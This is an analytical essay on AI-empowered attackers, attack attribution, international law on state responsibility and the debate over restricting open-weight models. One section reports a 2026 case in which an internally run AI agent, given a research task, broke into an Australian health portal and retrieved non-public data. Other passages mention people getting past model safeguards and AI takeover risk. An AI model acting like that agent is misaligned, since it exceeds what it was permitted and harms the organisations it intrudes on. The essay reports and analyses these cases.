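Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what happens when that changes. Suppose that states carry out 20% of serious cyberattacks and that 80% of state attacks look sophisticated. If *q* is the share of other attacks that look sophisticated, the chance that a sophisticated attack came from a state is:

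(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × *q*)

The sum is easier to follow with 100 attacks, of which 20 come from states and 80 from everyone else.

| | Before AI (*q* = 5%) | After AI (*q* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attacks by states | 16 | 16 |
| Sophisticated attacks by others | 4 | 48 |
| Chance that a sophisticated attack came from a state | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 16 ÷ 64 = 25% |

States behave the same way in both columns, but in the second, a sophisticated attack should raise the estimated chance that a state is responsible only from 20% to 25%, a small change. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The closest evidence comes from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts. The median account used 16 distinct hacking techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-resourced team five years earlier. The Chinese state group of 2025 used 30, and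 so did some accounts that the researchers rated as low risk.

The spread of hacking tools would also change the starting figure. If other hackers carried out ten times as many attacks while states carried out the same number, there would be 480 sophisticated attacks by others for every 16 by states. The chance that a given sophisticated attack came from a state would then be about 3%.

Other clues can make up for the lost one. Suppose states are ten times as likely as other hackers to go after the designs of military drones. For a sophisticated attack on a drone maker, the odds that a state was responsible then rise from 16 to 48 to 160 to 48, or from a 25% chance to 77%. Investigators can therefore still identify many state operations, but they have to rely more on the attackers' goals and less on their skill.

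### False leads

A hacker who uses a stolen account leaves a trail to the account's owner. One ShinyHunters affiliate stole a company's key, a kind of password that lets software use an AI model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks, during which the records linked the attacks to the company whose key was stolen. The French-speaking hacktivist of 2026 went further and wrote software that switched between stolen keys and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' normal use.

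Some attackers plant false clues. In February 2018 a program disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its creators had forged parts of the code to look like the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, they also contained false clues, though cruder ones.

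AI makes it easier to disguise who wrote a text. The FBI found Theodore Kaczynski only after his brother recognised the phrasing in Kaczynski's published essay. A model could now rewrite such an essay in a neutral style within a minute. Anthropic found propagandists asking Claude to make their text sound natural and to hide its state origins.

Investigators may not realise that an outbreak of disease was an attack. Doctors blamed some of the first anthrax infections in 2001 on spider bites and other harmless causes. The authorities suspected terrorism only after two colleagues arrived at the same Florida hospital with similar symptoms. After a religious group poisoned salad bars in Oregon in 1984, health officials at first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene. They learned the truth a year later, after the group's leader accused his followers.

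An ordinary disease with no letter attached would be harder still to recognise as an attack. Investigators could look for a strain that exists only in laboratories, signs of genetic engineering, or several outbreaks starting at once in unconnected places. But even years of research may not settle where a disease came from, and the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. An attacker would have a reason to reveal the attack if they wanted to terrify the public, but not if they only wanted people to die.

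### Blaming the wrong state

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the operation. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been teaching them. Investigators identified them within weeks, and the suspicion did no lasting damage.

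A more destructive attack would leave less time to identify the attacker. If a blackout killed hundreds of people during a crisis with China, the American president would face pressure to respond within days, before investigators had finished. In the 25% case above, retaliating against the suspected state would hit an uninvolved country three times out of four, giving that country its own reason to strike back. A terrorist who wanted two countries to fight might need only a convincing false trail rather than a very destructive weapon. In 1914 Princip's small group gave Austria-Hungary its reason for war with Serbia.

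Mistaken blame also undermines deterrence, because a government that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks has less reason to hold back. States can also exploit the confusion by posing as individuals. In 2016 a self-described lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 took credit for stealing documents from the US Democratic Party. American prosecutors later said that Russian military intelligence officers had invented the character. Such cover stories become easier to believe as real individuals become more capable.

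A government that waits until it is certain who attacked it may wait for years, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear. While it investigates, the government can repair systems, warn other targets and privately question the government it suspects. These steps do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Even identifying the right person does not establish whether his government is legally responsible for what he did.

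### What AI companies can see

AI has also given investigators a new source of evidence. After a normal break-in, they start with whatever the intruder forgot to delete. If the attacker used an AI model, the company that runs it may also have their instructions, target list and failed attempts. These records can reveal an attack before it happens. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates misuse, works out who is behind it "where the evidence allows", bans the accounts and shares findings with governments. The logs helped show that two of the Chinese-speaking hackers of 2026 were undergraduates, which code left on a victim's server probably wouldn't have revealed.

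A company sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic cannot follow a propaganda campaign once the material leaves Claude. It first found one Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers, who also confirmed who was involved. Attackers hide behind foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and resellers whose customers all look like one user. Outsiders can rarely inspect the logs, so the public has to trust the company's findings.

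When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the questions and answers never leave the machine, so no company has a copy. Investigators can read any record on the computer only after they find the attacker, who may already have deleted it. They can still look for other evidence, since a hacker has to connect to the victim's network, someone making a pathogen has to buy supplies, and anyone who rents computing power to run the model leaves a billing record. But the most detailed evidence is gone, and the attackers most worried about being caught have the strongest reason to get rid of it.

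AI can also search evidence that would take people lifetimes to read. In 2020 researchers led by Ethan Alley trained a model to identify which of more than 1,300 laboratories had engineered a piece of DNA, and it was right about 70% of the time. Such a tool would not have helped with the anthrax letters, because nobody had engineered those spores, and it would be less likely to identify a beginner who had never published a design. But if someone engineered a disease, it could give detectives a short list of laboratories to visit.

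Many attackers identify themselves. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, and terrorists often want credit for their cause. Their statements can be false or late, however. Osama bin Laden at first denied responsibility for September 11, and Aum Shinrikyo denied the subway attack. Lone killers who want fame usually make sure that people learn their names, but by then it is too late to prevent the attack.

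### An intrusion that nobody intended

All these methods assume that somebody meant to attack. In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, though nobody had asked it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had given it a research task about medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal program files and settings, retrieved some non-public data, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

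OpenAI, rather than the victim, identified the intruder, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI waited four more weeks to email the agency that runs Australia's Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The agency first heard from OpenAI 83 days after the intrusion. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. In October, one of its executives conceded to Australian lawmakers that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

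The intruder had tried two government health agencies in one night and found a flaw that let it control part of a server. An outside investigator with only the server's records could easily have mistaken this for the work of a spy or a data thief. Asking who would want the information, as investigators usually do, would not have helped, because the person who set the task wanted only a piece of research.

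OpenAI's logs made it possible to trace the intrusion to the agent, but they do not settle who should be held responsible. OpenAI chose to run the agent with fewer safeguards, though it never planned an attack. Because threatening the company could make it more careful, while threatening the agent would be pointless, it makes sense for deterrence to treat OpenAI as responsible.

The same accident could be dangerous between rivals. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI admitted what had happened. If a Chinese company's agent had entered an American military network, Washington might well have assumed espionage and doubted any explanation. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. Checking that excuse would require logs held by the accused company or government, which could edit or withhold them.

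In November, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A deadline for those reports could have saved weeks in the Medicare case. It would not help with an agent run at home by a private person, who might never find out that it had broken into a website.

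## What still separates a state from a non-state actor

A person who could kill as many people as an army would still not be a state. That person would govern nobody, sign no treaties and have no accepted right to use force. States and non-state actors differ in four ways:

1. Destructive capability: how much harm they can do.
2. Accepted authority: whether people regard their use of force as rightful.
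3. Control of territory and people: whether they govern anyone.
4. Responsibility in law: whether their acts count, between governments, as the acts of a state.

The argument about superempowered individuals concerns only destructive capability. The gap with states has narrowed a great deal in hacking and much less in mass killing. Destructive capability never cleanly separated states from non-state actors, since Hezbollah had more rockets before its 2024 war with Israel than most countries do. A better weapon doesn't bring authority, territory or legal standing, because these depend on how other people and governments treat an actor.

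### The right to use force

Max Weber defined the state by its means because he thought nobody could define it by its aims. His 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* describes a state as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Other people use violence too, but in Weber's view they have a right to it only as far as the state permits, as when the law lets a householder fight off a burglar.

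A murderer therefore doesn't break the monopoly, because hardly anyone thinks he had the right to kill. The same would be true of someone who released a disease and killed a million people, because the deaths would give him no authority over the survivors.

A state loses its monopoly on legitimate force when people start to accept somebody else's force. In 2013, residents of the Mexican state of Michoacán took up arms against a drug cartel that the police had failed to stop, and drove it out of several towns. The government enrolled many of them in an official rural force the following year, which restored its claim to decide who may carry a gun. States lose authority this way in many places, usually because of corruption and years of failed policing, but it also takes a rival whom people will obey, which a lone attacker is not.

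### Territory and people

The International Committee of the Red Cross estimated in 2025 that about 200 million people lived in areas that armed groups controlled or were fighting to control. Control of territory is therefore also becoming less exclusive to states, but because of organised groups rather than individuals. Governing a town takes people to guard the roads, collect taxes, settle disputes and keep the water running. AI could do some of the paperwork and help a small group watch the inhabitants, but the group would still need people to staff checkpoints.

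### When a private act counts as a state's

Whether a government must answer for an attack depends on legal attribution, the rules by which a private person's act counts as the act of a state. The standard statement of these rules is a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. An act is attributable to a state in any of these cases:

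- An official carried it out in an official capacity, even against orders.
- A private person carried it out on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (article 8).
- Someone was doing the government's work because the real authorities had collapsed, and the circumstances called for it (article 9).
- Rebels carried it out and later became the government (article 10).
- The state acknowledged the act afterwards and adopted it as its own (article 11).

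Most disputes about militias, hackers and other helpers depend on what "control" means in article 8. The leading case concerns the contras, rebels the United States supported against the government of Nicaragua in the 1980s. Nicaragua argued that the contras were effectively American mercenaries, and that their murders and kidnappings were therefore American acts.

The International Court of Justice (1986) held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' crimes in Nicaragua. Financing, training and equipping a force, choosing its targets and planning its operations as a whole were not enough. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. The court accepted that the contras had at one time depended on American help for their most important operations, but they kept fighting after Congress cut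 off military aid in October 1984, which suggested that they could act independently. The court still held the United States responsible for what it had done itself.

In 1999 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for the government in Belgrade. According to IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest from the archive of the UN war crimes tribunals, the appeal judges asked only for "overall control". A state has this if it pays and arms a group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, even if it doesn't order each operation. The judges reasoned that members of an organised group follow its commanders, so a state that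 controls the group as a whole controls what they do.

They did not extend this to a private person, or to a group without military organisation. There the state must have given specific instructions for the act, or publicly approved it afterwards. The two tests therefore differ less than their names suggest:

| What the state does | Its act under *Nicaragua*? | Its act under *Tadić*? |
|---|---|---|
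| Pays, arms and trains a militia | No | No |
| Also helps to plan the militia's operations in general | No | Yes |
| Directs the particular operation | Yes | Yes |
| Pays a lone hacker who chooses the targets | No | No |
| Tells a lone hacker which target to attack | Yes | Yes |

The commission played down the conflict, pointing out that the tribunal was judging a man's criminal guilt, not a state's responsibility. The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, in a case Bosnia had brought against Serbia in 1993, and rejected "overall control" as the test for whether a state is responsible. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) explains that the court ruled Serbia was not directly responsible for the genocide of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995 but had broken its duty to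 prevent it.

These rules become easier to exploit as the number of people needed for an attack falls. A state that once needed a militia, with commanders and a supply line for investigators to find, may be able to get the same result from one person. Under either test, the state can avoid responsibility for the attack if it pays that person but never names a target. Under the 2007 ruling, however, a government can still be liable for its own failures. A government that knowingly let a private laboratory on its soil make a biological weapon would breach its duties under Resolution 1540, regardless of who gave the orders.

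### Striking back on another state's territory

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. The drafters were thinking mainly of attacks by states. If an armed group attacks from a country whose government had no part in the attack, the victim state can hardly reach the group without using force on that country's territory.

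The United States and several allies rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under it, a state attacked by an armed group based in another country may use force there without that country's consent if its government will not or cannot stop the group. The United States gave this justification in September 2014 for bombing Islamic State in Syria. Any such force must still be necessary and proportionate.

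Opponents think the exception is becoming so broad that it leaves little of the rule. In a paper to the United Nations, Mexico (2025) counted at least 78 claims of self-defence under article 51 since 2021, and at least 13 states that had gone beyond the article since 2014. By its account, only a few states, mostly Western, have embraced the doctrine, and the silence of the others does not amount to agreement, because governments are often unaware of the letters in which states report such attacks to the Security Council. Mexico also complains that a few states, all of which have used the doctrine, keep blocking its proposal for a formal debate. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise says state practice increasingly stretches the Charter's framework.

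If self-defence required an attack by a state, as the strict view holds, Israel would have had no right to respond with force to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, applies the commission's rules and finds that the attack was not the act of any state. No evidence showed that another government had directed it, and the Iranian president's congratulations fell short of adopting it. Tsagourias also criticises the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. He argues instead that article 51 applies to any armed attack, whoever carries it out, and that lawful self-defence excuses the incidental violation of the host state's sovereignty.

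His reading seems better suited to a world where small groups can do great harm, but it would rarely justify a strike on a superempowered individual. If the attacker is in Germany, the German police can make an arrest, so a strike is unnecessary. If a hacker steals data from within a country that refuses to help, the theft is not an armed attack. The hard case is a person preparing a mass killing in a country whose government does nothing.

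States also disagree about timing. According to Just Security, a significant number hold that the right of self-defence arises only after an armed attack has happened. With a contagious disease, that could mean waiting until it was too late. But striking on suspicion has gone wrong before. In August 1998, the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that it believed was helping to make nerve agent, on the same day that it fired cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden's camps. The evidence later looked weak, and Sudan lost a major source of its medicines.

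### The Houthis

The Houthi movement has most of the features of a state but lacks wide recognition from other governments. It seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and came to rule the area where most Yemenis live, running courts, collecting taxes and maintaining an army. From November 2023 it attacked more than a hundred merchant ships in and around the Red Sea, sinking four. Yet nearly every government recognises a rival administration that the Houthis drove out of the capital.

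The Houthis' attacks on ships are probably not the acts of Yemen. Tsagourias thinks article 9 didn't cover Hamas because it had pushed the Palestinian Authority out of Gaza instead of stepping in when the Authority collapsed, and the same reasoning applies to the Houthis. But if the Houthis ever became Yemen's recognised government, article 10 would make their past attacks acts of Yemen, and the new government could face claims for the sunken ships.

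Arming and training the Houthis would not make their attacks acts of Iran under either test, though helping to plan the attacks might under *Tadić*. A movement can also hide its sponsor's role by claiming the sponsor's attack as its own. The Houthis claimed a 2019 drone attack on Saudi oil installations that Brookings' *Cascading chaos* attributes to Iran.

In practice, other governments have treated the Houthis much like a hostile state. The United States bombed them and in May 2025 agreed to a truce with them through Oman. The Houthis' military power and territory made it worthwhile to deal with them this way. They had acquired both with the conventional tools of an army, allies and a foreign sponsor.

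### Students and freelancers

In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice found that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state only when Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, endorsed it and decided to continue it.

No government has endorsed the work of the Chinese-speaking hackers of 2026, two of whom were undergraduates. Some of what they collected suited Chinese intelligence, but that doesn't show that the state instructed them. Anthropic found that all of their hands-on break-ins targeted victims inside China, which is an odd choice for agents of the Chinese state. Unless someone finds evidence that the state ordered or directed the work, the students are legally private individuals, even if one of them later takes a government job.

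The Russian freelancers who wrote software for a drone swarm claimed to have state funding. Even if they did, funding alone would not make their acts the state's under either test. If the Russian army bought the software and used it, that use would count as an act of the state, because soldiers are officials and their acts always do.

Contractors have closer ties to the state, but proving those ties is still hard. Anthropic describes an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, probably run by someone working for Chinese state security. Although the company could read much of what the operator had asked Claude to do, it had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than an official. Attribution under Article 8 depends on the government's instructions to the operator. Those usually pass through some other channel, so they don't appear in the AI company's records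 of what the operator asked the model to do.

### Companies

The East India Company went much further in competing with states than any technology firm has. In the early nineteenth century it governed large parts of India with an army of about 260,000 men. It did so under a royal charter, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies had become powers in their own right. They set and enforce the rules of a digital world that governments only partly control. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts before Congress or the courts had acted against him. Bremmer thought such companies would increasingly shape world politics alongside states. In a 2025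 sequel, *The Technopolar Paradox*, he worried more that their power was merging with the American government's.

Starlink is the best example of such power in a war. Elon Musk's company SpaceX activated the satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon relied on it to communicate and to fly drones. Later that year Ukraine asked for coverage near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that it could attack the Russian fleet with drone boats. Musk refused, so a private citizen in effect decided where a country could fight. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

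Musk's power to make that decision came from owning something an army needed and could not replace quickly, and it required no destructive capability. It was less secure than it looked, because SpaceX needs American licences to launch rockets and earns billions of dollars from American government contracts. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave the American government more say over the terms.

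The American government has since fought a company over the same kind of dependence. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The following month, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

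The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

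The government's worry was reasonable in principle, since an army that depends on a model has a problem if the supplier can change how the model behaves. Ukraine had learned this from Starlink. Courts have disagreed about whether the worry justified this particular label. Either way, the government could shut the company out of military work with a legal finding, and the company's remedy was to ask judges, who are part of the state, to overrule it. Bremmer is right that such companies have power that states need, but they don't have the authority to decide a dispute with a government.

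### The state's promise of security

The political case for obeying a state rests partly on protection. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes argued that people give up their freedom to use force because a sovereign, which he called Leviathan, will keep them safe from each other. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), the lawyer Gabriella Blum and the journalist Benjamin Wittes ask what happens to this bargain when "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". The book covers networked computers, biotechnology and robotics.

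*The Future of Violence* describes a world of "many-to-many" threats, in which individuals have more power to attack than before and are more exposed to attack by strangers. Borders protect people less, and private companies run much of what needs defending. Liberal thinkers justified giving up some liberty by arguing that protection makes the remaining liberty worth having. If the state can no longer protect people, they have given up liberty for little. According to its publisher, the book concludes that governments that fail to protect people will lose their legitimacy.

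CIMA's *All Cybersecurity All the Time, Part II* reports that Blum went further at the launch, saying that "the existence of the nation state is in peril". The book seems less gloomy. According to American University's *Book Review*, Wittes and Blum expect states to remain the main providers of security, because only states have both the ability to disrupt and deter attackers and a reason to cooperate across borders. They want governments to have more surveillance powers, and compare this to Rome sending patrols out on its roads, which until then had helped bandits as well as travellers. They also want manufacturers to build in safety features and software companies to bear some liability for unsafe products.

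They reject the idea that security always reduces liberty. Airport screening is intrusive, but it lets people fly without fear. This argument works for a search that is brief, visible and the same for everyone, but it is less convincing for secret monitoring of what people read and write, which can make them less free even if it also makes them safer.

The prediction about legitimacy is the weakest part of their argument. After September 11, the government's worst failure to protect Americans in recent history, President Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks. Frightened people turned to the state because nobody else was offering to protect them. A series of attacks that the government plainly could not stop might have the opposite effect, but people would still need somewhere else to turn, as they had in Michoacán. I expect they would demand a stronger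 state long before they gave up on the state.

### The same tools in the hands of states

States can use the same technology that empowers individuals, and they have more money and data, as well as legal powers that nobody else has. A security service can order a phone company to hand over its records, use an AI model to compare them with tax files and border crossings, and arrest the person it finds. A hacker with the same model has to steal the records and can't arrest anyone.

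Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a consultant to Mali's security authorities who used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. An individual could do little with such a design without a government that could require the networks to connect to the system. The report also describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs and had once employed many teams of analysts. With an AI assistant, a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month.

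The attempt to recruit Uyghurs in Syria shows the difference most clearly. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies, which it could have done for anyone with an account. But the operator looked for people with relatives still living in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Finding such people is useful only if somebody can threaten or reward their relatives, which requires control of the place where the relatives live.

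AI may therefore narrow the gap in destructive capability while widening the gap in control over people. A government that can track every citizen's phone may still be unable to stop a hacker abroad or recognise an engineered disease in time. Some states will also gain more than others. AI surveillance needs a working bureaucracy, with officials who follow up on what the software finds, and governments that already struggle to control their territory are the least likely to have one.

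## Restricting access to AI, and the power this gives

The argument about superempowered individuals ends with a recommendation to restrict the most dangerous AI capabilities to a few actors. Someone can accept every premise and still reject the recommendation, because whoever controls access gains power over everyone else.

### The case for restriction

Safety advocates who favour restriction argue that a few organisations are easier to watch than millions of people. If five companies and a few governments hold a capability, inspectors know where to go, staff can report wrongdoing, and every holder has something to lose. If a hundred million people hold it, nobody knows whom to watch, and if one in a million has a motive to do harm, that is about a hundred people. These advocates have to assume that a bad government is easier to restrain than an unknown person, but not that governments and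 companies are good.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* adds an economic reason. Expertise is a large part of the cost of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so these weapons get cheaper as AI supplies that expertise, and the AI itself gets cheaper too. Even a model built for another purpose could help, since one trained to help medical researchers study how viruses change could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Unless governments act first, the capability spreads through ordinary research and trade.

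The article claims that its main example, Aum Shinrikyo, would have had weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal" with better technical help. That claim is too confident, because secrecy and putting the wrong people in charge also held Aum back, and the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial finished no more often with AI than without it.

A better reason for caution is that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, whereas a government can later loosen restrictions that prove too strict. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for options between fully open and fully closed release, points out that users can also get past a published model's safeguards, either by training the model further or finding prompts that defeat them. When nobody knows how large a risk is, waiting preserves the choice between publishing the model and restricting it.

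These reasons could support quite different policies. A company might check who uses one capability, or a government might ban open-weight models altogether. The objections are much stronger against a ban.

### Concentrated power

Restricting access leaves the strongest AI with the organisations that already have the most of it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, at the expense of everyone who depends on them. It describes open-weight models as a valuable protection against this, though they require strong defences.

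Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar case from experience. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began as a response to one company's attempt to control how people reached the web. Its report describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither group had to ask anyone's permission. But people don't fear models like these, so the examples are evidence against a broad ban and barely count against limits on the few most capable systems.

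The darker version of the objection is that states have killed far more people than private groups. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. His term for this was "democide", which includes genocide, massacres, deliberate famine and deaths in camps, but not deaths in battle. He later raised the total for the century to 262 million, mainly by counting the famine under Mao Zedong and more deaths under colonial rule.

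Many scholars think Rummel's figures are too high. He combined published estimates of very uneven quality, and Tomislav Dulić showed in 2004 that this badly inflated his total for Yugoslavia under Tito. Rummel attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule. The historian Timothy Snyder, writing after the Soviet archives opened, estimated deliberate killings under Stalin at about six million, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

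Even after these corrections, governments have killed far more people than private groups have. A third of Rummel's first total would still be about 56 million people. The Global Terrorism Database records fewer than half a million deaths from terrorism between 1970 and 2020, which is less than a hundredth of that number, though over a shorter period.

Advocates of restriction can reply that states killed more people than private individuals did because states had armies, prisons and control of the food supply. We can't tell from the record what individuals would have done with comparable means. Advocates can also question whether open models protect anyone from a murderous government. An open-weight model might help a journalist analyse leaked documents or let a small country avoid depending on an American company, but it won't stop soldiers who come to arrest or kill people.

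Rummel thought that unchecked power led governments to kill, and that democracies killed far fewer of their own citizens than dictatorships did. If he was right, restricting access to AI is tolerable when courts, voters and a free press can check the people who still have it, but dangerous otherwise.

AI could weaken those checks. Past mass killings needed thousands of soldiers, clerks and guards, some of whom refused, warned the victims or told the world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis which argues that power is spread out today partly because economies and states need people's labour, thought and consent. A government that could replace its clerks and guards with AI would depend less on people's consent. So if access were restricted to an accountable few, as advocates propose, those few might not stay accountable.

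### How experts compare the two dangers

Saeri and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison of the two dangers. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

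| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical countermeasures | Experts who put it in their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

The differences are too small to rank the dangers. The 95% range is 16.9% to 26.4% for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for one from centralised power. Weapons and cyberattacks came first among all 24 risks as a top concern, and centralised power came second.

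The study's categories are also broader than the dispute over access. "Dangerous capabilities" includes AI systems that cause harm through accidents or by pursuing goals of their own. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers attacks by states as well as by individuals, and "centralised power" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The study didn't examine whether restricting access would reduce one danger while increasing another. But it does show that concentrated power is a mainstream worry among AI experts, who rated it about as serious as AI-assisted attacks.

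A third danger, that AI systems take control from humanity, can outweigh the dangers from terrorists and tyrants. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs the risks and benefits of publishing models that could help people make weapons of mass death. Its author worries most about AI takeover and says that this largely determines the conclusion. Two people could therefore agree about terrorists and tyrants but disagree about open-weight models, because they expect openness to affect the risk of takeover differently.

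### Bostrom's preventive policing

Nick Bostrom's remedy goes well beyond restricting AI. He thinks that if anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction at home, governments would have to be able to stop almost every attempt. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes one way to do this, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones record continuously, and software searches the recordings for forbidden activity. If it finds something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send a police unit. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person a year, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

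The Orwellian names suggest that he knows the system sounds dystopian, and he doesn't recommend building it today. He acknowledges that a despot could use it to crush all opposition, and he warns that building the means of "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to use them. Stronger global governance, the other half of his remedy, carries a similar danger, because people could not escape a bad world government. He suggests some protections, such as blurring faces until they are needed for an investigation and monitoring the officers themselves.

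These protections work only while the people in charge want them to. A government that controls the recordings can change the software, appoint the auditors and decide what counts as suspicious. Bostrom would reply that devastation is worse, and in his "easy nukes" world he may be right. But a permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe on the scale he is trying to prevent. Deciding whether to build the panopticon means comparing the chances of devastation and permanent tyranny, and nobody has good estimates of either.

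Anyone who fears such surveillance has a reason to accept some restrictions on AI. If a dangerous capability exists only on a few companies' computers, a government can inspect those companies, but if it runs on any laptop, a government determined to prevent attacks has to watch people at home. Bostrom also discusses narrower controls that would leave most people alone, such as limiting access to dangerous materials and instruments. Monitoring by AI companies is less intrusive than watching people at home but more intrusive than these controls, because hundreds of millions of innocent users type private things into the companies' services.

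### How much time restriction buys

Restricting the strongest models delays the spread of their abilities but doesn't prevent it, because open-weight models catch up. The latest measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with a general index of ability, and Mozilla uses the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 public and private tests.

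| Comparison | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same date (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
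| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on private tests, probably because developers can train on public questions or similar material. Headline scores may therefore make these models look closer to the frontier than they are. The hacking figure matters more to this argument than the general ones, and a figure for biology would matter even more.

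The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. If the United States alone had banned open-weight models, Ergo would have disappeared and the 93-day lag would have stayed the same. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability does little good unless defenders use the time to prepare. Suppose a capability, once widespread, would lead to one successful attack a year for ten years. A four-month delay prevents a third of an attack on average, leaving about 9.7. If defenders also use those months to halve the attackers' chance of success, about 4.8 remain.

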